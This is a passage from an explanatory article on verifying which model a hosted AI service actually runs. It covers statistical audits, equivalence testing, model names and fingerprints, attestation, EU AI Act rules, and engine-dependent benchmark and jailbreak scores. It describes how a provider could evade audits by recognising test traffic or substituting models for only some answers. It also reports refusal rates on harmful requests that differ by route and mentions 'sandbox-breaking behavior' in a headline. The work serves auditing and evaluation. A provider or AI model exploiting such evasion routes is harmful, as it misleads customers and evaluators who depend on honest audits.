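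*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by giving the trusted copy the host's own text. At each position, the trusted copy reads the host's text so far and computes what the next token should have been. An early flip then counts as one small discrepancy and doesn't affect the rest. This is also fast, because the model can process all the positions of a finished text at once.

A tester can still check randomly sampled outputs if they know the random numbers. Many engines sample by adding a random number, multiplied by the temperature, to each token's logit and choosing the token with the highest total. The random numbers come from a seed, so a tester with the same seed can reproduce them. In the toy vocabulary from earlier, the logits of "all", "the", "your" and "that" are 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5. Suppose the temperature is 1 and the seed gives 0.2, 0.6, 0.1 and 0.9. The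 totals are 1.4, 1.5, 0.2 and 0.4, so the host should have written "the".

The score for each position is the highest total minus the total of the token the host wrote. The score is 0 if the host wrote "the", 0.1 if it wrote "all", and 1.3 if it wrote "your". Rounding could easily explain a score of 0.1, but 1.3 would take a much larger disturbance. Over 98 per cent of tokens usually match exactly, so the tester has to average the scores over many positions.

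Karvonen and colleagues decided how large an average is acceptable by first running the model correctly on two types of GPU, with one or four GPUs at a time. The scores from these runs show how much variation harmless rounding produces, and the tester flags only deployments that exceed it. With this threshold, about 300 tokens were enough to recognise a 4-bit copy almost without error. Detecting a deployment that had only rounded its cache to 8 bits took between 1,000 and 5,000 tokens.

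For one mixture-of-experts model, though, the Transformers library produced larger discrepancies than the 8-bit cache did, so Karvonen and colleagues had to tolerate both or neither. They excluded Transformers from the acceptable runs for that model, and say that users have to decide for themselves which differences count as noise.

Most hosts don't reveal their seeds, but the method still works with greedy decoding, which uses no random numbers. In November 2025 Karvonen and colleagues used it to test five companies that served Llama 3.1 8B, with about 500,000 tokens from each. Groq's output was close to that of the 16-bit reference, and SiliconFlow's was close to that of the 8-bit version it advertised. The outputs of Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra were further away. Cerebras and DeepInfra were using an older chat template with an older system prompt, which probably accounts for much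 of the gap.

### A set of acceptable deployments

Hosts choose their own temperatures, repetition penalties and default system prompts, and seldom document them, so a test against a single reference would flag many hosts that run the right model. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) allows for this variation in its null hypothesis, which is that the answers come from one of 16 to 19 acceptable configurations, including copies with 8-bit and 4-bit weights.

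The method is meant to detect hosts that secretly answer some requests with a cheaper model. The tester runs the advertised model locally and measures how unlikely it is to produce each of the host's answers, compared with a typical answer of its own. A different temperature or system prompt makes all the answers somewhat more or less likely, so the tester first adjusts the temperature until the average answer looks normal. If the host has used a substitute model, a few answers will still be very unlikely, and the tester counts these.

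Mei and colleagues tried this on 26 endpoints they had classed as honest based on the hosts' own descriptions and a short check. No endpoint caused a false alarm in more than 7 per cent of simulated audits. When one answer in ten came from a substitute, 200 requests were enough to detect it at least 69 per cent of the time in 13 of 16 settings. Versions of Gao and colleagues' test that made the same allowances had no power in the settings where Mei and colleagues compared them. The weakest result was for substitution with the previous release of the advertised model, which one version of *API-TAIL* almost never detected in long answers.

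The verdicts depended on which configurations were considered acceptable. One model's developer applies a repetition penalty on its own service. When Mei and colleagues removed such penalties from the acceptable set, audits flagged the developer's endpoint 27 per cent of the time. A host that openly adds its own system prompt failed up to 99 per cent of audits, presumably because no configuration in the set included a similar prompt.

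### Failing to find a difference

All of these tests assume that the deployments are the same and look for evidence that they differ. If they find none, the deployments may be the same, or the sample may have been too small to reveal a difference. Zhang and colleagues say that passing their tests does not prove a service authentic. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) points out that existing audits generally fix the number of queries by design, so an auditor can't tell in advance how many are needed to achieve a given error rate.

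Large samples cause the opposite problem. Two deployments with different chips or engines almost never have exactly the same output distribution, so with enough samples a two-sample test will reject sameness even if no user could notice the difference. Suppose deployment A's true score on a kind of question is 70 per cent and deployment B's is 69. If 1,000 questions to each give those scores, the p-value is 0.63, so the test doesn't reject sameness. If 100,000 questions to each give the same scores, the p-value is about one in a million.

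An equivalence test puts the burden of proof on the claim that two deployments score the same. The tester first decides how large a difference would matter, say 2 percentage points, and takes as the null hypothesis that the true scores differ by at least that much. The tester then runs two one-sided tests, one of the hypothesis that A is better by 2 points or more and the other of the hypothesis that B is. If both hypotheses are rejected at the 5 per cent level, the tester can conclude that the scores are equivalent within 2 points. In practice it is enough to compute a 90 per cent confidence interval for the difference and check that it lies entirely between −2 and 2. Drug regulators use this procedure to decide whether the body absorbs a generic medicine as it does the original.

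Suppose A answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly and B answers 690 of another 1,000. The observed difference is 1 point, and its standard error is

√(0.70 × 0.30 / 1,000 + 0.69 × 0.31 / 1,000) = 0.0206, or 2.06 points.

The 90 per cent interval extends 1.645 standard errors to each side of the observed difference, so it runs from −2.4 to 4.4 points. It includes zero, so the tester has not shown a difference, and it extends beyond both −2 and 2, so they have not shown equivalence either. A sample of 1,000 questions was too small to show one or the other.

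If the observed gap stayed at 1 point, the interval would fit within the 2-point margin once it extended less than 1 point to each side, which takes about 11,500 questions per deployment. A planned test would need more, because if the true gap is 1 point, the observed gap will be larger than that about half the time. An 80 per cent chance of success takes about 26,000 questions. With the 198 questions in GPQA-Diamond, the interval would extend 7.6 points to each side.

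### Asking both the same questions

Pairing can reduce these numbers considerably. If both deployments answer the same 1,000 questions, those that both get right or both get wrong say nothing about which is better. Only the questions that one of them gets right and the other gets wrong matter. If A alone is right on *b* of *n* questions and B alone on *c*, the difference is (b − c)/n and its standard error is √(b + c − (b − c)²/n)/n. In every row below, A scores 700 and B scores 690:

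| Only A right | Only B right | 90% interval for the difference, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 217 | 207 | −2.4 to 4.4 |
| 55 | 45 | −0.6 to 2.6 |
| 30 | 20 | −0.2 to 2.2 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.1 to 1.9 |

The top row shows the result expected if the two deployments' mistakes were unrelated, in which case pairing doesn't help. But two deployments of one model tend to fail on the same questions. In the row with 30 disagreements, 1,000 questions are enough to show equivalence within 2 points. The interval in that row also excludes zero, so the same data show both a difference and equivalence, which is possible because a real difference can be too small to matter.

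Blagojevich and Sunderland tested quantized copies of the model Clef on 31,275 paired questions. For the 4-bit NVFP4 copy, the 90 per cent interval for the loss of accuracy runs from 0.45 to 0.84 points, so the copy is clearly less accurate than the original but still equivalent to it within 1 point. For the 8-bit Q8_0 copy, the interval runs from −0.01 to 0.15 points, which establishes equivalence within a much narrower margin.

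Comparing rates of rare behaviour requires large samples, even when the deployments agree. Suppose A gives a dangerous answer to 0.1 per cent of prompts, and an evaluator wants to rule out that B's rate is higher by 0.05 percentage points or more. A single one-sided test is enough, since a lower rate would be welcome. Even if the observed rates were equal, the test would need about 22,000 unpaired prompts per deployment.

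### What a customer cannot find out

Cai and colleagues tested how well a customer could detect a substituted model, with mostly discouraging results. Subtle changes were hard to spot. Classifiers trained to tell the answers of four models from those of their 8-bit copies were right between 48.7 and 51.7 per cent of the time, no better than guessing. Benchmarks did little better, with Llama 3 70B scoring 78.2 per cent on MMLU and its FP8 copy 77.8. Asking a model what it is reveals at most its family, and a system prompt can change even that answer.

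A customer who received the probability of each token could detect differences much better than one who saw only the text, because probabilities reveal small changes that rarely alter the text. But in March 2025, four of the 11 providers that Cai and colleagues surveyed returned no probabilities, and two more returned them only for the chosen token. The probabilities also varied somewhat with the engine and the GPU, so the customer would still have to allow for small differences. If a model's weights are private, the customer has no trusted copy for comparison and can compare a service only with the developer's own service or with the same service's past behaviour.

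The tests are least reliable against a provider who tries to avoid detection. Such a provider can treat an audit differently from ordinary traffic if they recognise it, or dilute the evidence by using a substitute model for only some of the answers. In one of Cai and colleagues' experiments, Gao and colleagues' test lost nearly all its power when only a fifth of the answers came from an 8-bit quantized copy. *API-TAIL* has since made progress on detecting partial substitution by a different model, but it treats quantized copies as legitimate and so doesn't test for them.

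Auditors can make evasion harder by using prompts that resemble ordinary work and repeating the test at irregular times. *DiFR* leaves a provider much less room to evade detection, since a known seed determines almost every token, but at ordinary temperatures the provider must accept the customer's seed and disclose how it samples. Cai and colleagues concluded that no software-only method was dependable against a determined provider. They looked instead to attestation, in which the provider's hardware supplies cryptographic evidence of what it ran.

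## What a model name refers to

Before a provider can prove what it ran, someone has to decide what that includes. A customer's request often contains little more than a model name and a prompt, and the provider's software supplies the rest. The served system is everything that shapes the answer, including the weights, the serving stack, the system prompt, any filters, the sampling settings, and the routing that determines which server handles the request.

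Changing any of these parts can change test results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that safety instructions in the system prompt of claude.ai, the company's chat site, improved the model's handling of harmful requests. Someone who tested the same weights without that prompt would have seen the model handle those requests less well.

### Served system and service object

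Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, define another unit, the service object, as a list of eight items:

S = (v, p, π, W, C, L, R, t)

Here *v* is the model variant, *p* the company that hosts it, π the request format and features it supports, *W* the longest text it accepts, *C* its prices, *L* its speed, *R* its reliability and *t* the time of measurement.

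This list suits a customer who is choosing a host. If deployment B's operator halves its price, B becomes a different service object, but it is still the same served system, and any evaluation of its answers still holds. A new system prompt changes the served system but does not have to change any of the eight items. The list also has no separate item for filters or sampling settings, although Li and colleagues mention safety wrappers and quantization among the things that vary between hosts.

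A service object's definition includes the time, *t*, so one endpoint is strictly a different service object on Monday and on Tuesday. By this definition, a service never stays the same unless we leave out *t*. A served system has no date in its definition, so it can last for months or change within the hour.

Li and colleagues also distinguish three levels at which people use model names. A claim about a checkpoint needs evidence about the exact weights, a claim about a variant concerns one named release, and a claim about a family combines several variants. In their data from late 2025, 24 of 29 hosts offered at least one DeepSeek model, so "DeepSeek" alone could mean any of at least 24 endpoints. They calculate that sending each Qwen3-32B request to a suitable host, instead of always using the official service, would have cut costs by 37.8 per cent. But the saving is worthwhile only if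 the hosts' answers were equally good, which Li and colleagues did not show.

### One set of weights, two names

In November 2026 Anthropic released one model under two names, Claude Fable 5.2 for general use and Claude Mythos 5.2 for vetted organisations in cybersecurity and the life sciences. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes them as "the same underlying model". Fable has stricter safeguards, including filters that detect risky requests in cybersecurity and biology. The system card for the previous version, 5.1, is more exact and describes two configurations with identical weights.

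Fable and Mythos have the same weights, so they count as one model if a model is identified with its weights or with the function those weights define. But they are served as two separate systems, and in this case each name refers to a served system.

The name Fable 5.2 also covers more than one set of weights. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, most Claude applications send requests flagged for cybersecurity to Opus 4.8, a less capable model, and requests flagged for biology to Opus 5. Developers using the API have to configure this fallback themselves.

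Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks and the underlying model can solve 80. Fable's filters flag 20 tasks, including 15 that the underlying model could have solved, and the fallback model solves 10 of those 20. Without filters, the score is 80. With filters, "Fable 5.2" scores 75 (65 + 10) in an application that uses the fallback, and 65 for a developer who hasn't set one up, because the flagged tasks then fail.

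Anthropic publishes a single score for most benchmarks, measured on Fable, and adds or substitutes a Mythos score where Fable's safeguards intervene. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of scientific computing tasks, Fable scored 74.6 per cent and Mythos 75.3. For a test of rediscovering known software vulnerabilities, Anthropic gives only the Mythos score, 89.6 per cent, so Fable customers cannot tell from it how Fable would perform.

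Mythos and Fable can share an evaluation of ordinary programming or chart reading if the system prompt and serving stack are the same and no filter is triggered during the test. An evaluator can check whether any filter was triggered by counting flagged requests. Dangerous abilities are better tested on Mythos, because the result shows what the shared weights could do for someone who got past Fable's filters. That result is a worst case for Fable and overstates what most Fable users can get.

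Testers need a separate measurement on Fable to find out how often the filters block harmless requests and how hard they are to evade. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that early testing of Fable 5.2 showed about 55 per cent fewer blocks than Fable 5.1. Blocks fell by about 60 per cent in cybersecurity and 40 per cent in biology, but none of these figures applies to Mythos.

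A small average difference between the two products does not justify reusing a safety result from one for the other. In everyday use they may seem almost identical. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, the announcement of an earlier pair, reports that Fable 5's safeguards intervened in under 5 per cent of sessions on average. But those sessions are concentrated in the subjects that safety evaluators most want to test.

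The name "Mythos" is also imprecise. The 5.1 system card describes Mythos in one place as having more permissive safeguards than Fable and in another as having none. It also says that different programmes relax different safeguards for life scientists and security teams. Two vetted customers may therefore be using different served systems under the same name, and neither system is necessarily the one that was evaluated.

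The safeguards can also change while the name stays the same. Anthropic announced an update to Fable 5's biology safeguards that substantially reduced false alarms. According to the change log in the model's system card, *Claude Fable 5*, another safeguard, which covers work on developing frontier language models, now hands requests to an Opus model. A count of Fable 5's refusals made before these changes may no longer be accurate, even if the weights have not changed.

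Sometimes the evaluated weights are different too. The blogger thezvi points out in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that METR, an organisation that tests AI systems' abilities, had examined an early version called "Model 3 Early". It was stronger at AI research than the model Anthropic released. METR's results in the system card for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 therefore come from a different checkpoint than the released model.

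### Bound and unbound claims

Ristea and Mavroudis define terms for the relation between a name and a system. An identifier can be a model name, a version string or a hash. A resolution is a mapping *r* that takes an identifier *i* to a system configuration *r*(*i*), or to the symbol ⊥ if the identifier matches no configuration. For a hosted model, the provider's routing performs this mapping.

An identifier has referential stability over a context *C* if *r*(*i*; *c*) is the same configuration for every observation *c* in *C*. The context can be a period of time, a country, a group of users or some combination of these. Suppose a provider changes its system prompt at the end of 31 May and changes nothing else in May or June. The model's name is stable over each month, but not over the two months together. A name could also be stable for customers in Europe but not worldwide.

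A claim about a system is bound if the system's identifier leads to some configuration and is stable over the context in which people want to use the claim. Otherwise it is unbound. Stability alone is not enough, because a retired name that always returns an error is also stable. Suppose an evaluator finds in May that a system refuses 95 per cent of harmful requests, and by June nobody can reach that system through its name. The finding is bound for use in May but unbound for use in June, though it may still be true of the May system.

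Ristea and Mavroudis divide a safety claim into two parts. The first is that a tested configuration had the claimed property. The second is that people who later use the model's name will get that configuration. If a second team later measures a different refusal rate, either part could be false, and the team usually can't tell which. Regulators faced the same difficulty after reports in late December 2025 that xAI's model Grok could generate harmful images. It remains unclear which version produced the images and which version xAI later deployed to fix the problem.

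Git, a system for tracking versions of code, uses identifiers with different degrees of stability. It computes a commit hash from the content itself, so the hash always refers to the same content. A branch name is supposed to move to newer versions, while a tag is supposed to stay where it is, though people can move it. Model names such as "gpt-4o" resemble branch names, and dated names such as "gpt-4o-2024-08-06" resemble tags, since users have to rely on the provider not to move them.

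The definition of stability is inexact. It first requires "the same configuration", but Ristea and Mavroudis then call a name unstable only if it leads to "materially different" configurations. Under the stricter requirement, the name of a service that runs on two types of GPU would be unstable even if no user could tell them apart. The looser one requires someone to decide which differences are material for a given claim. This takes an equivalence relation, with all the difficulties of choosing a tolerance.

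### 69,600 fingerprints

OpenAI's older programming interface returns a field called `system_fingerprint` with each answer, which is meant to identify the configuration that produced that answer. Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 of these values between March and May 2026, 11,600 for each of six model names. They sent the requests in groups of 100 from a single account, using the same prompt and seed each time and a temperature of zero.

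| Model name | Share of the commonest fingerprint | Distinct fingerprints |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | 18.8% | 37 |
| gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | 14.8% | 77 |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | 10.2% | 129 |
| gpt-4o | 10.4% | 137 |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | 8.4% | 163 |
| gpt-4.1 | 7.2% | 223 |

No name came close to having a single fingerprint. Even for the most stable name, at least 81 per cent of randomly chosen pairs of answers have different fingerprints, because the chance of a match can't exceed the share of the most common fingerprint. The requests were identical, so the variation must come from OpenAI's side. Ristea and Mavroudis conclude that the fingerprint field is useless as a stable reference, even for dated names.

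That conclusion holds for the fingerprint field itself, but it does not show that users of gpt-4.1 were dealing with 223 models, or that the system's behaviour changed whenever its fingerprint did. OpenAI has not published exactly what the fingerprint depends on. A new fingerprint might reflect new weights, but it might also reflect another group of servers or a software update that leaves every answer unchanged. The survey counted fingerprints and did not report whether the answers differed.

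Overlaps between the names suggest that many of the changes were harmless. The undated name gpt-4o shared 121 fingerprints with gpt-4o-2024-08-06, as expected if OpenAI was sending requests for both to the same systems, as its documentation describes. The other two dated versions of GPT-4o shared no fingerprints with any other name. The fingerprints therefore seem to depend partly on the model and partly on details of the servers. If so, 37 fingerprints could come from one checkpoint running on 37 slightly different installations.

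Ristea and Mavroudis partly accept this point when they discuss monitoring a service through its answers. They describe the variation as noise that a monitor has to tolerate and not treat as evidence of a new model. A direct check would be to send many different prompts, group the answers by fingerprint and compare the groups with a two-sample test.

An unchanged fingerprint would not be conclusive either, because the provider decides what the field covers and may leave out a filter that runs before or after the model. OpenAI now marks the field as deprecated and has left it out of its newer interface, so customers of that interface don't get a fingerprint at all.

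### Two routes to one Gemini name

An experiment in June 2026 showed the opposite problem, in which behaviour differed although the version string was the same. A researcher sent 100 harmful requests to Google's model gemini-3.1-pro-preview, simultaneously through Google's own programming interface and through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many hosts. Eleven language models from different developers graded the answers. By their median verdict, 57 per cent of the answers through OpenRouter were harmful, against 12 per cent of those directly from Google.

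To check whether the method could have produced this gap, the researcher sent both requests in each pair through OpenRouter, and about 19 per cent succeeded on each side. The researcher also made OpenRouter use each of two Google backends in turn. Both returned the same dated version string, but one explicitly accepted 27 of the 100 requests and the other accepted two. The count excludes some answers that lacked a standard marker, though nearly all of those from the second backend were refusals.

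Behaviour under one version string also changed over time. By the same count, the number of requests accepted through OpenRouter under one string fell from 57 on the first day to 19 twelve days later, with 57, 35 and 39 in between. The standard error of the difference between 57 and 19 is about 6.3 points, so random sampling can't explain a fall of 38. The cause could be a change in the served system or in how OpenRouter divided its traffic between backends.

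The cause of the gap between the routes is also unknown. The two routes may have used the same weights with different hidden instructions. When the model refused a request through Google's own interface, it often cited a numbered rule that the researcher had never given it, but it never did so through one of the OpenRouter backends. A customer can't tell whether Google's software added the rule or the model made it up.

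This evidence comes from one person's study of one model name through one router. OpenRouter supplied the labels for the two backends, and nobody outside the company can check exactly what it forwarded. Most of the results rest on a single answer to each request. Between the first two runs, 36 of the 100 decisions changed, even though the total was 57 both times. The experiment shows that one name and version string can cover very different refusal rates, but not how common this is.

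### What attestation would prove

A provider could replace an unverifiable version string with cryptographic attestation. Ristea and Mavroudis describe a design based on a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer that isolates a program from the rest of the machine. It would work roughly like this:

1. The provider loads the weights, the inference engine and the settings into the protected environment.
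2. The hardware computes a hash of what the provider has loaded. This hash is called the measurement.
3. The hardware signs a report that ties the measurement to a signing key, which only the protected program can use.
4. The program signs each answer with that key.
5. The customer checks both signatures and compares the measurement with the one that an evaluator recorded during testing.

If the measurements match, the customer knows that the answer came from the configuration the evaluator tested, without seeing the weights. Tuning a new system to imitate the old one on an auditor's questions doesn't help a provider pass, because the comparison doesn't depend on the answers. Behavioural fingerprinting can't offer this guarantee, though it works without the provider's help.

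Even with attestation, the provider can still put a new system behind an old model name, but the measurement will change and the customer can notice. In Ristea and Mavroudis's terms, the measurement, unlike the name, always leads to the same configuration, so an evaluator should attach a result to the measurement.

Customers would still have to trust several parties. The chip maker has to keep its own keys secure and build hardware that isolates the program. Somebody has to inspect the measured software, because verifying its hash doesn't show whether it is well written. Ristea and Mavroudis also assume that the provider sets up the environment correctly, and they warn that the design doesn't protect against a provider who controls the entire attestation infrastructure. They add that commercial services would need suitable hardware, substantial engineering and a system for managing keys.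 Another approach is to use a zero-knowledge proof, which proves mathematically that a computation used weights with a given hash, without revealing the weights.

The scope of the measurement matters as much as who signs it. Suppose a provider attests only the weights of a medical assistant, and an evaluator finds that the assistant recommends a doctor in 98 per cent of serious cases. The provider then deletes "Always recommend seeing a doctor" from the system prompt. The assistant's behaviour may change a great deal, but the hash of the weights stays the same and every signature is still valid. Attesting only the weights would also fail to distinguish Fable 5.1 from Mythos 5.1.

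A single hash of the whole served system would change when the sentence was deleted, but it would also change if someone corrected a comma. Some chat templates insert the current date, so a hash of the finished prompt would change every day. The provider could avoid this daily change by signing a hash of the template before the software fills in the date. It could also sign a separate hash for each component, so that a customer could see that the system prompt was new but the weights and filter were unchanged, and decide whether the old evaluation still applied.

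Routing is harder to cover. When a Fable filter passes a question to Opus, a signature from the Opus server proves which model answered, but not that the filter worked as it did during the evaluation. The filter would also have to run in a protected environment, and the signed record would have to include its decision.

### When the law counts a new model

Legislators also have to decide when a changed model is a new one, because a new model can bring new duties. The European Union's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 (European Commission, 2025). It covers general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and include the large language models discussed here. WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) explains that, under recital 97 of the Act, modifying or fine-tuning a model can produce a new one, but the recital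 doesn't specify when the company that made the change becomes responsible as a provider. The Commission's guidelines set one rule for the original provider and another for everyone else.

For the original provider, a model's life begins when the large pre-training run starts, the first and longest stage of training. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports that the guidelines treat all the provider's later development as part of the same model's life. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) adds that this includes fine-tuning by the provider or on its behalf, before or after release. Two deployments are therefore the same model if one company developed both from the same pre-training run. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 would presumably count as a single model.

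Under this rule, a model can change a great deal and remain the same model in law. An update like the one that made GPT-4o excessively agreeable would not create a new model. The Act still requires the provider to keep its technical documentation current, but an outside evaluator who relied on the model's legal identity would have no warning that an old result might be out of date.

According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*, another company that modifies the model becomes a provider if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. This criterion concerns what the model can do, but under the guidelines a change is presumed significant if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the original took 9 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, the threshold is 3 × 10²⁴. If the company doesn't know the original figure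 and can't estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for others.

The two rules can give opposite results for identical work. If a developer trains its own model further, using 40 per cent of the original computing power, the result still counts as the same model. If another company downloads the original weights and does exactly the same training, that company becomes the provider of a new model, even if the two weight files match byte for byte.

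Computing power is also an imperfect proxy for a change in capability or risk. A short fine-tune that taught a model to stop refusing dangerous requests could use far less than a third of the original computation and matter much more than a long one that improved its Finnish. Under Freshfields' summary, such a modification could still count as significant. The European Commission's *General FAQ* seems less open to this, since it says that modifiers become providers "specifically when" they exceed the one-third threshold. If five companies in turn each added a quarter of the original computation, none of them would cross the threshold, though together they would have used more computation than the model's developer did.

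Deployment B's operator rounded the weights to 8 bits, which takes very little computation and no training, so it would fall far below the threshold. Legally, B would therefore still be running the developer's model, regardless of what an evaluator found. Orrick notes that even a company that crosses the threshold has a provider's obligations only for its modification. In effect, the original documentation continues to cover the rest of the model. This makes sense if the change is confined to one ability, but less so if further training has changed the model's behaviour more generally.

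California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), as Ristea and Mavroudis summarise it, requires developers to disclose and justify any substantial modification to their AI systems. The criterion is the size of the change, regardless of who made it, but the word "substantial" alone does not specify what to measure. A new system prompt changes none of the weights and requires no training, but it can change a system's answers more than a fine-tune does. A developer might therefore have to disclose a new prompt if it measures modifications by behaviour, but not if it measures them by training.

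## When an evaluation result carries over to another deployment

Under the EU's rules, deployments A and B would count as one legal model, but an evaluator who has measured A still has to decide what to say about B. The reasoning has three steps:

1. Deployment A has property P.
2. A and B are equivalent in sense R.
3. So B has property P.

The conclusion follows only if two deployments that stand in relation R can never differ in P. Legal identity fails this test for refusal rates, because an update can make a model refuse fewer requests without turning it into a new model in law. Each property needs its own relation:

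| What the evaluator found on A | Enough to carry it to B | Not enough |
|---|---|---|
| 78% accuracy on a benchmark | B's score on that benchmark is within 2 points (so B scores 76 to 80) | B's score on another benchmark is within 2 points |
| A lead of 3 points over a rival model | Each model's score moves by less than 1.5 points between the two stacks | Each score may move by 2 points |
| Refusal of 95% of a set of harmful requests | On those requests, no event is more than 2 points likelier on one than on the other (so B refuses 93% to 97%) | A and B are equally accurate |
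| At most one dangerous act in 1,000 requests | A and B have the same output distribution | No event is more than 2 points likelier on one than on the other |

A ranking is more fragile than a score because the scores of both models can change. If the leading model loses 2 points on B's stack and the second model gains 2, a lead of 3 points becomes a deficit of 1.

An evaluator can often make the inference valid by claiming less. If B's score is within 2 points of A's 78, the evaluator can conclude that B scores at least 75, but not that B scores 78. R also has to take less work to establish than P, because an evaluator who already knows B's accuracy doesn't need to infer it from A's. For instance, someone might establish R by comparing two checksums and two settings files.

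### Five engines and one set of weights

People who reuse a published score usually rely on both deployments having the same weights. Pape and colleagues tested how well scores carry over between engines when the weights are the same. They compared vLLM, SGLang, llama.cpp, LMDeploy and Ollama with Hugging Face's Transformers library, using five models with 4 to 30 billion parameters. They ran all the models in FP16 on one H100 GPU, with greedy decoding and one request at a time, so quantization, batch size and different chips could not explain any differences in scores. They also applied the chat template themselves and averaged each result over 12 random seeds.

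The table gives the gap between the highest and lowest score, in percentage points. GPQA is the set of 198 science questions that Epoch AI also used, SimpleQA tests short factual answers, and LiveCodeBench tests programming.

| Model | GSM8K | GPQA | SimpleQA | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 0.4 | 4.1 | 0.4 | 3.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.2 | 3.5 | 0.8 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.1 | 5.3 | 0.4 | 2.6 |
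| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B | 16.6 | 8.6 | 1.0 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 Thinking 30B | 0.4 | 3.5 | 1.4 | 5.7 |

The 16.6-point gap comes from two of the six engines. On GSM8K, the DeepSeek model scored 61.9 per cent with Ollama and 73.5 with LMDeploy, but between 78.2 and 78.5 with the other four. Further runs on another type of GPU, and at a temperature of 0.7, produced gaps of similar size, so neither the H100 nor greedy decoding caused the gap.

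Rankings carried over better than scores. Pape and colleagues ranked the five models for each combination of engine and benchmark, and 19 of the 20 rankings matched those from the reference library. This is limited evidence that rankings of close models carry over, because most of the models were far apart. The DeepSeek model already had the lowest GSM8K score with the reference library, so losing 16.6 points could not lower its rank. The one reversal was between two close models on GPQA, where Qwen3 4B led the DeepSeek model by five questions with the reference library and trailed it by one with LMDeploy.

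Pape and colleagues also tested the models' safety with JailbreakBench, a set of prompts designed to get harmful answers out of a model. For the DeepSeek model, the prompts' success rate varied by 8.9 percentage points between engines and was about 52 per cent with vLLM. Llama 3.1 8B resisted nearly all the prompts on every engine, even though its GSM8K score had varied by ten points. So how much a model's mathematics score varies between engines doesn't predict how much its safety results will vary.

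### Defaults and drift

Pape and colleagues traced the differences to two kinds of cause. The larger effects came from default settings that added an extra start-of-text token to the prompt or penalized repetition when choosing tokens. Removing the extra token from LMDeploy raised the DeepSeek model's GSM8K score by 4.7 points, to the level of the other engines. With Ollama, removing the token added 7.35 points and turning off the repetition penalty added 11.67. Ollama's two gains add up to more than the whole gap, so the two faults probably affected many of the same answers.

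The remaining cause is numerical drift from rounding, which raised some scores and lowered others. Turning off prefix caching raised the DeepSeek model's GPQA score by 3.54 points (seven questions) with Ollama and lowered it by 0.51 points with llama.cpp. Changing LMDeploy's tie-breaking rule lowered the score by 3.54 points.

Once someone notices a faulty default, the operator can correct it, and a score from another engine then becomes a much better guide. Drift remains, because the optimisations that cause it also make the engines fast. It matters mainly for claims that depend on a difference of a few points, including many claims that one model is better than another. Pape and colleagues looked for causes only on GSM8K and GPQA, so nobody knows how much of the 8.9-point difference in jailbreaks would disappear if the defaults were corrected.

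In August 2026, Masoudian, Elchafei and colleagues tried to measure how much each kind of cause contributes, in *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect of Inference*. They ran three models of 1 to 1.5 billion weights through five frameworks and six benchmarks, first with greedy decoding and then with progressively less controlled settings. The variance between frameworks was 0.00074 with greedy decoding and 0.00190 when each framework used its own defaults. Masoudian and colleagues therefore attribute about 39 per cent of the variation an ordinary user sees to the framework itself, and the rest to sampling and default settings.

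Rounding does not explain all of that 39 per cent. LangChain, one of the frameworks, used the same copy of the model in memory as the reference and differed only in how it prepared the prompt, yet Llama's scores moved by 4.9 points on average. Ollama loaded a separately converted copy of the weights. The remaining 61 per cent also depends on some extreme defaults, since vLLM stopped each answer after 16 tokens and Hugging Face's library after 20, while Ollama set no limit.

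A default repetition penalty may explain a difference that Masoudian and colleagues attribute to vLLM's kernels. With greedy decoding, vLLM's scores matched the reference almost exactly for Llama and Gemma but differed by 2.5 points on average for Qwen. By default, the reference library applied a repetition penalty of 1.1 to Qwen and none to the other two models, while vLLM applied none to any of them. The listed settings for the greedy runs do not include this penalty. When the researchers later gave all the frameworks the same penalty, Qwen's average difference on factual questions fell by more than half. They turned on sampling at the same time, so this doesn't prove that the penalty caused the difference, but it suggests that a correctable default can be mistaken for unavoidable drift.

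### Hosted services

Customers of a hosting company usually can't correct the company's defaults. Epoch AI found that the choice of host affected every model it tried. It ran GPQA four times for each combination of model and host and counted requests that kept failing as wrong answers, but it makes sure that hardly any such errors remain in the scores it normally publishes.

A score that counts only delivered answers measures something different from one that counts every request. Suppose B fails to answer 10 per cent of requests and answers 80 per cent of the others correctly. Its score is 80 if we count only delivered answers and 72 if we count every request. A's score of 80 might then carry over to the answers B delivers, but not to the experience of B's customers. Other failures are harder to classify, such as answers that ran past a ten-minute limit, or cases where a few models repeated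 part of an answer until they reached their token limit.

The age of the model also mattered. Hosts served the fairly new GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than the established Qwen3. Epoch AI notes that new models often have serving bugs that hosts later fix. Evaluators want results as soon as a model appears, which is when a score from one host is least likely to carry over to another.

When a model uses tools, the evaluator's own software can affect the score as much as the host does. Part of that software is the scaffold, the program that gives the model its tools and instructions. Epoch AI reports that changing the scaffold shifted results on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real programs, by up to 11 per cent for GPT-5 and 15 per cent for Kimi K2 Thinking. The developer MiniMax reported a difference of 23 percentage points on tau-bench, a test of customer-service tasks, between its own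 programming interface and the standard one. An evaluator who carries such a score from one deployment to another has to keep the scaffold and the interface the same, or include them in the claim.

### Different texts and the same conclusions

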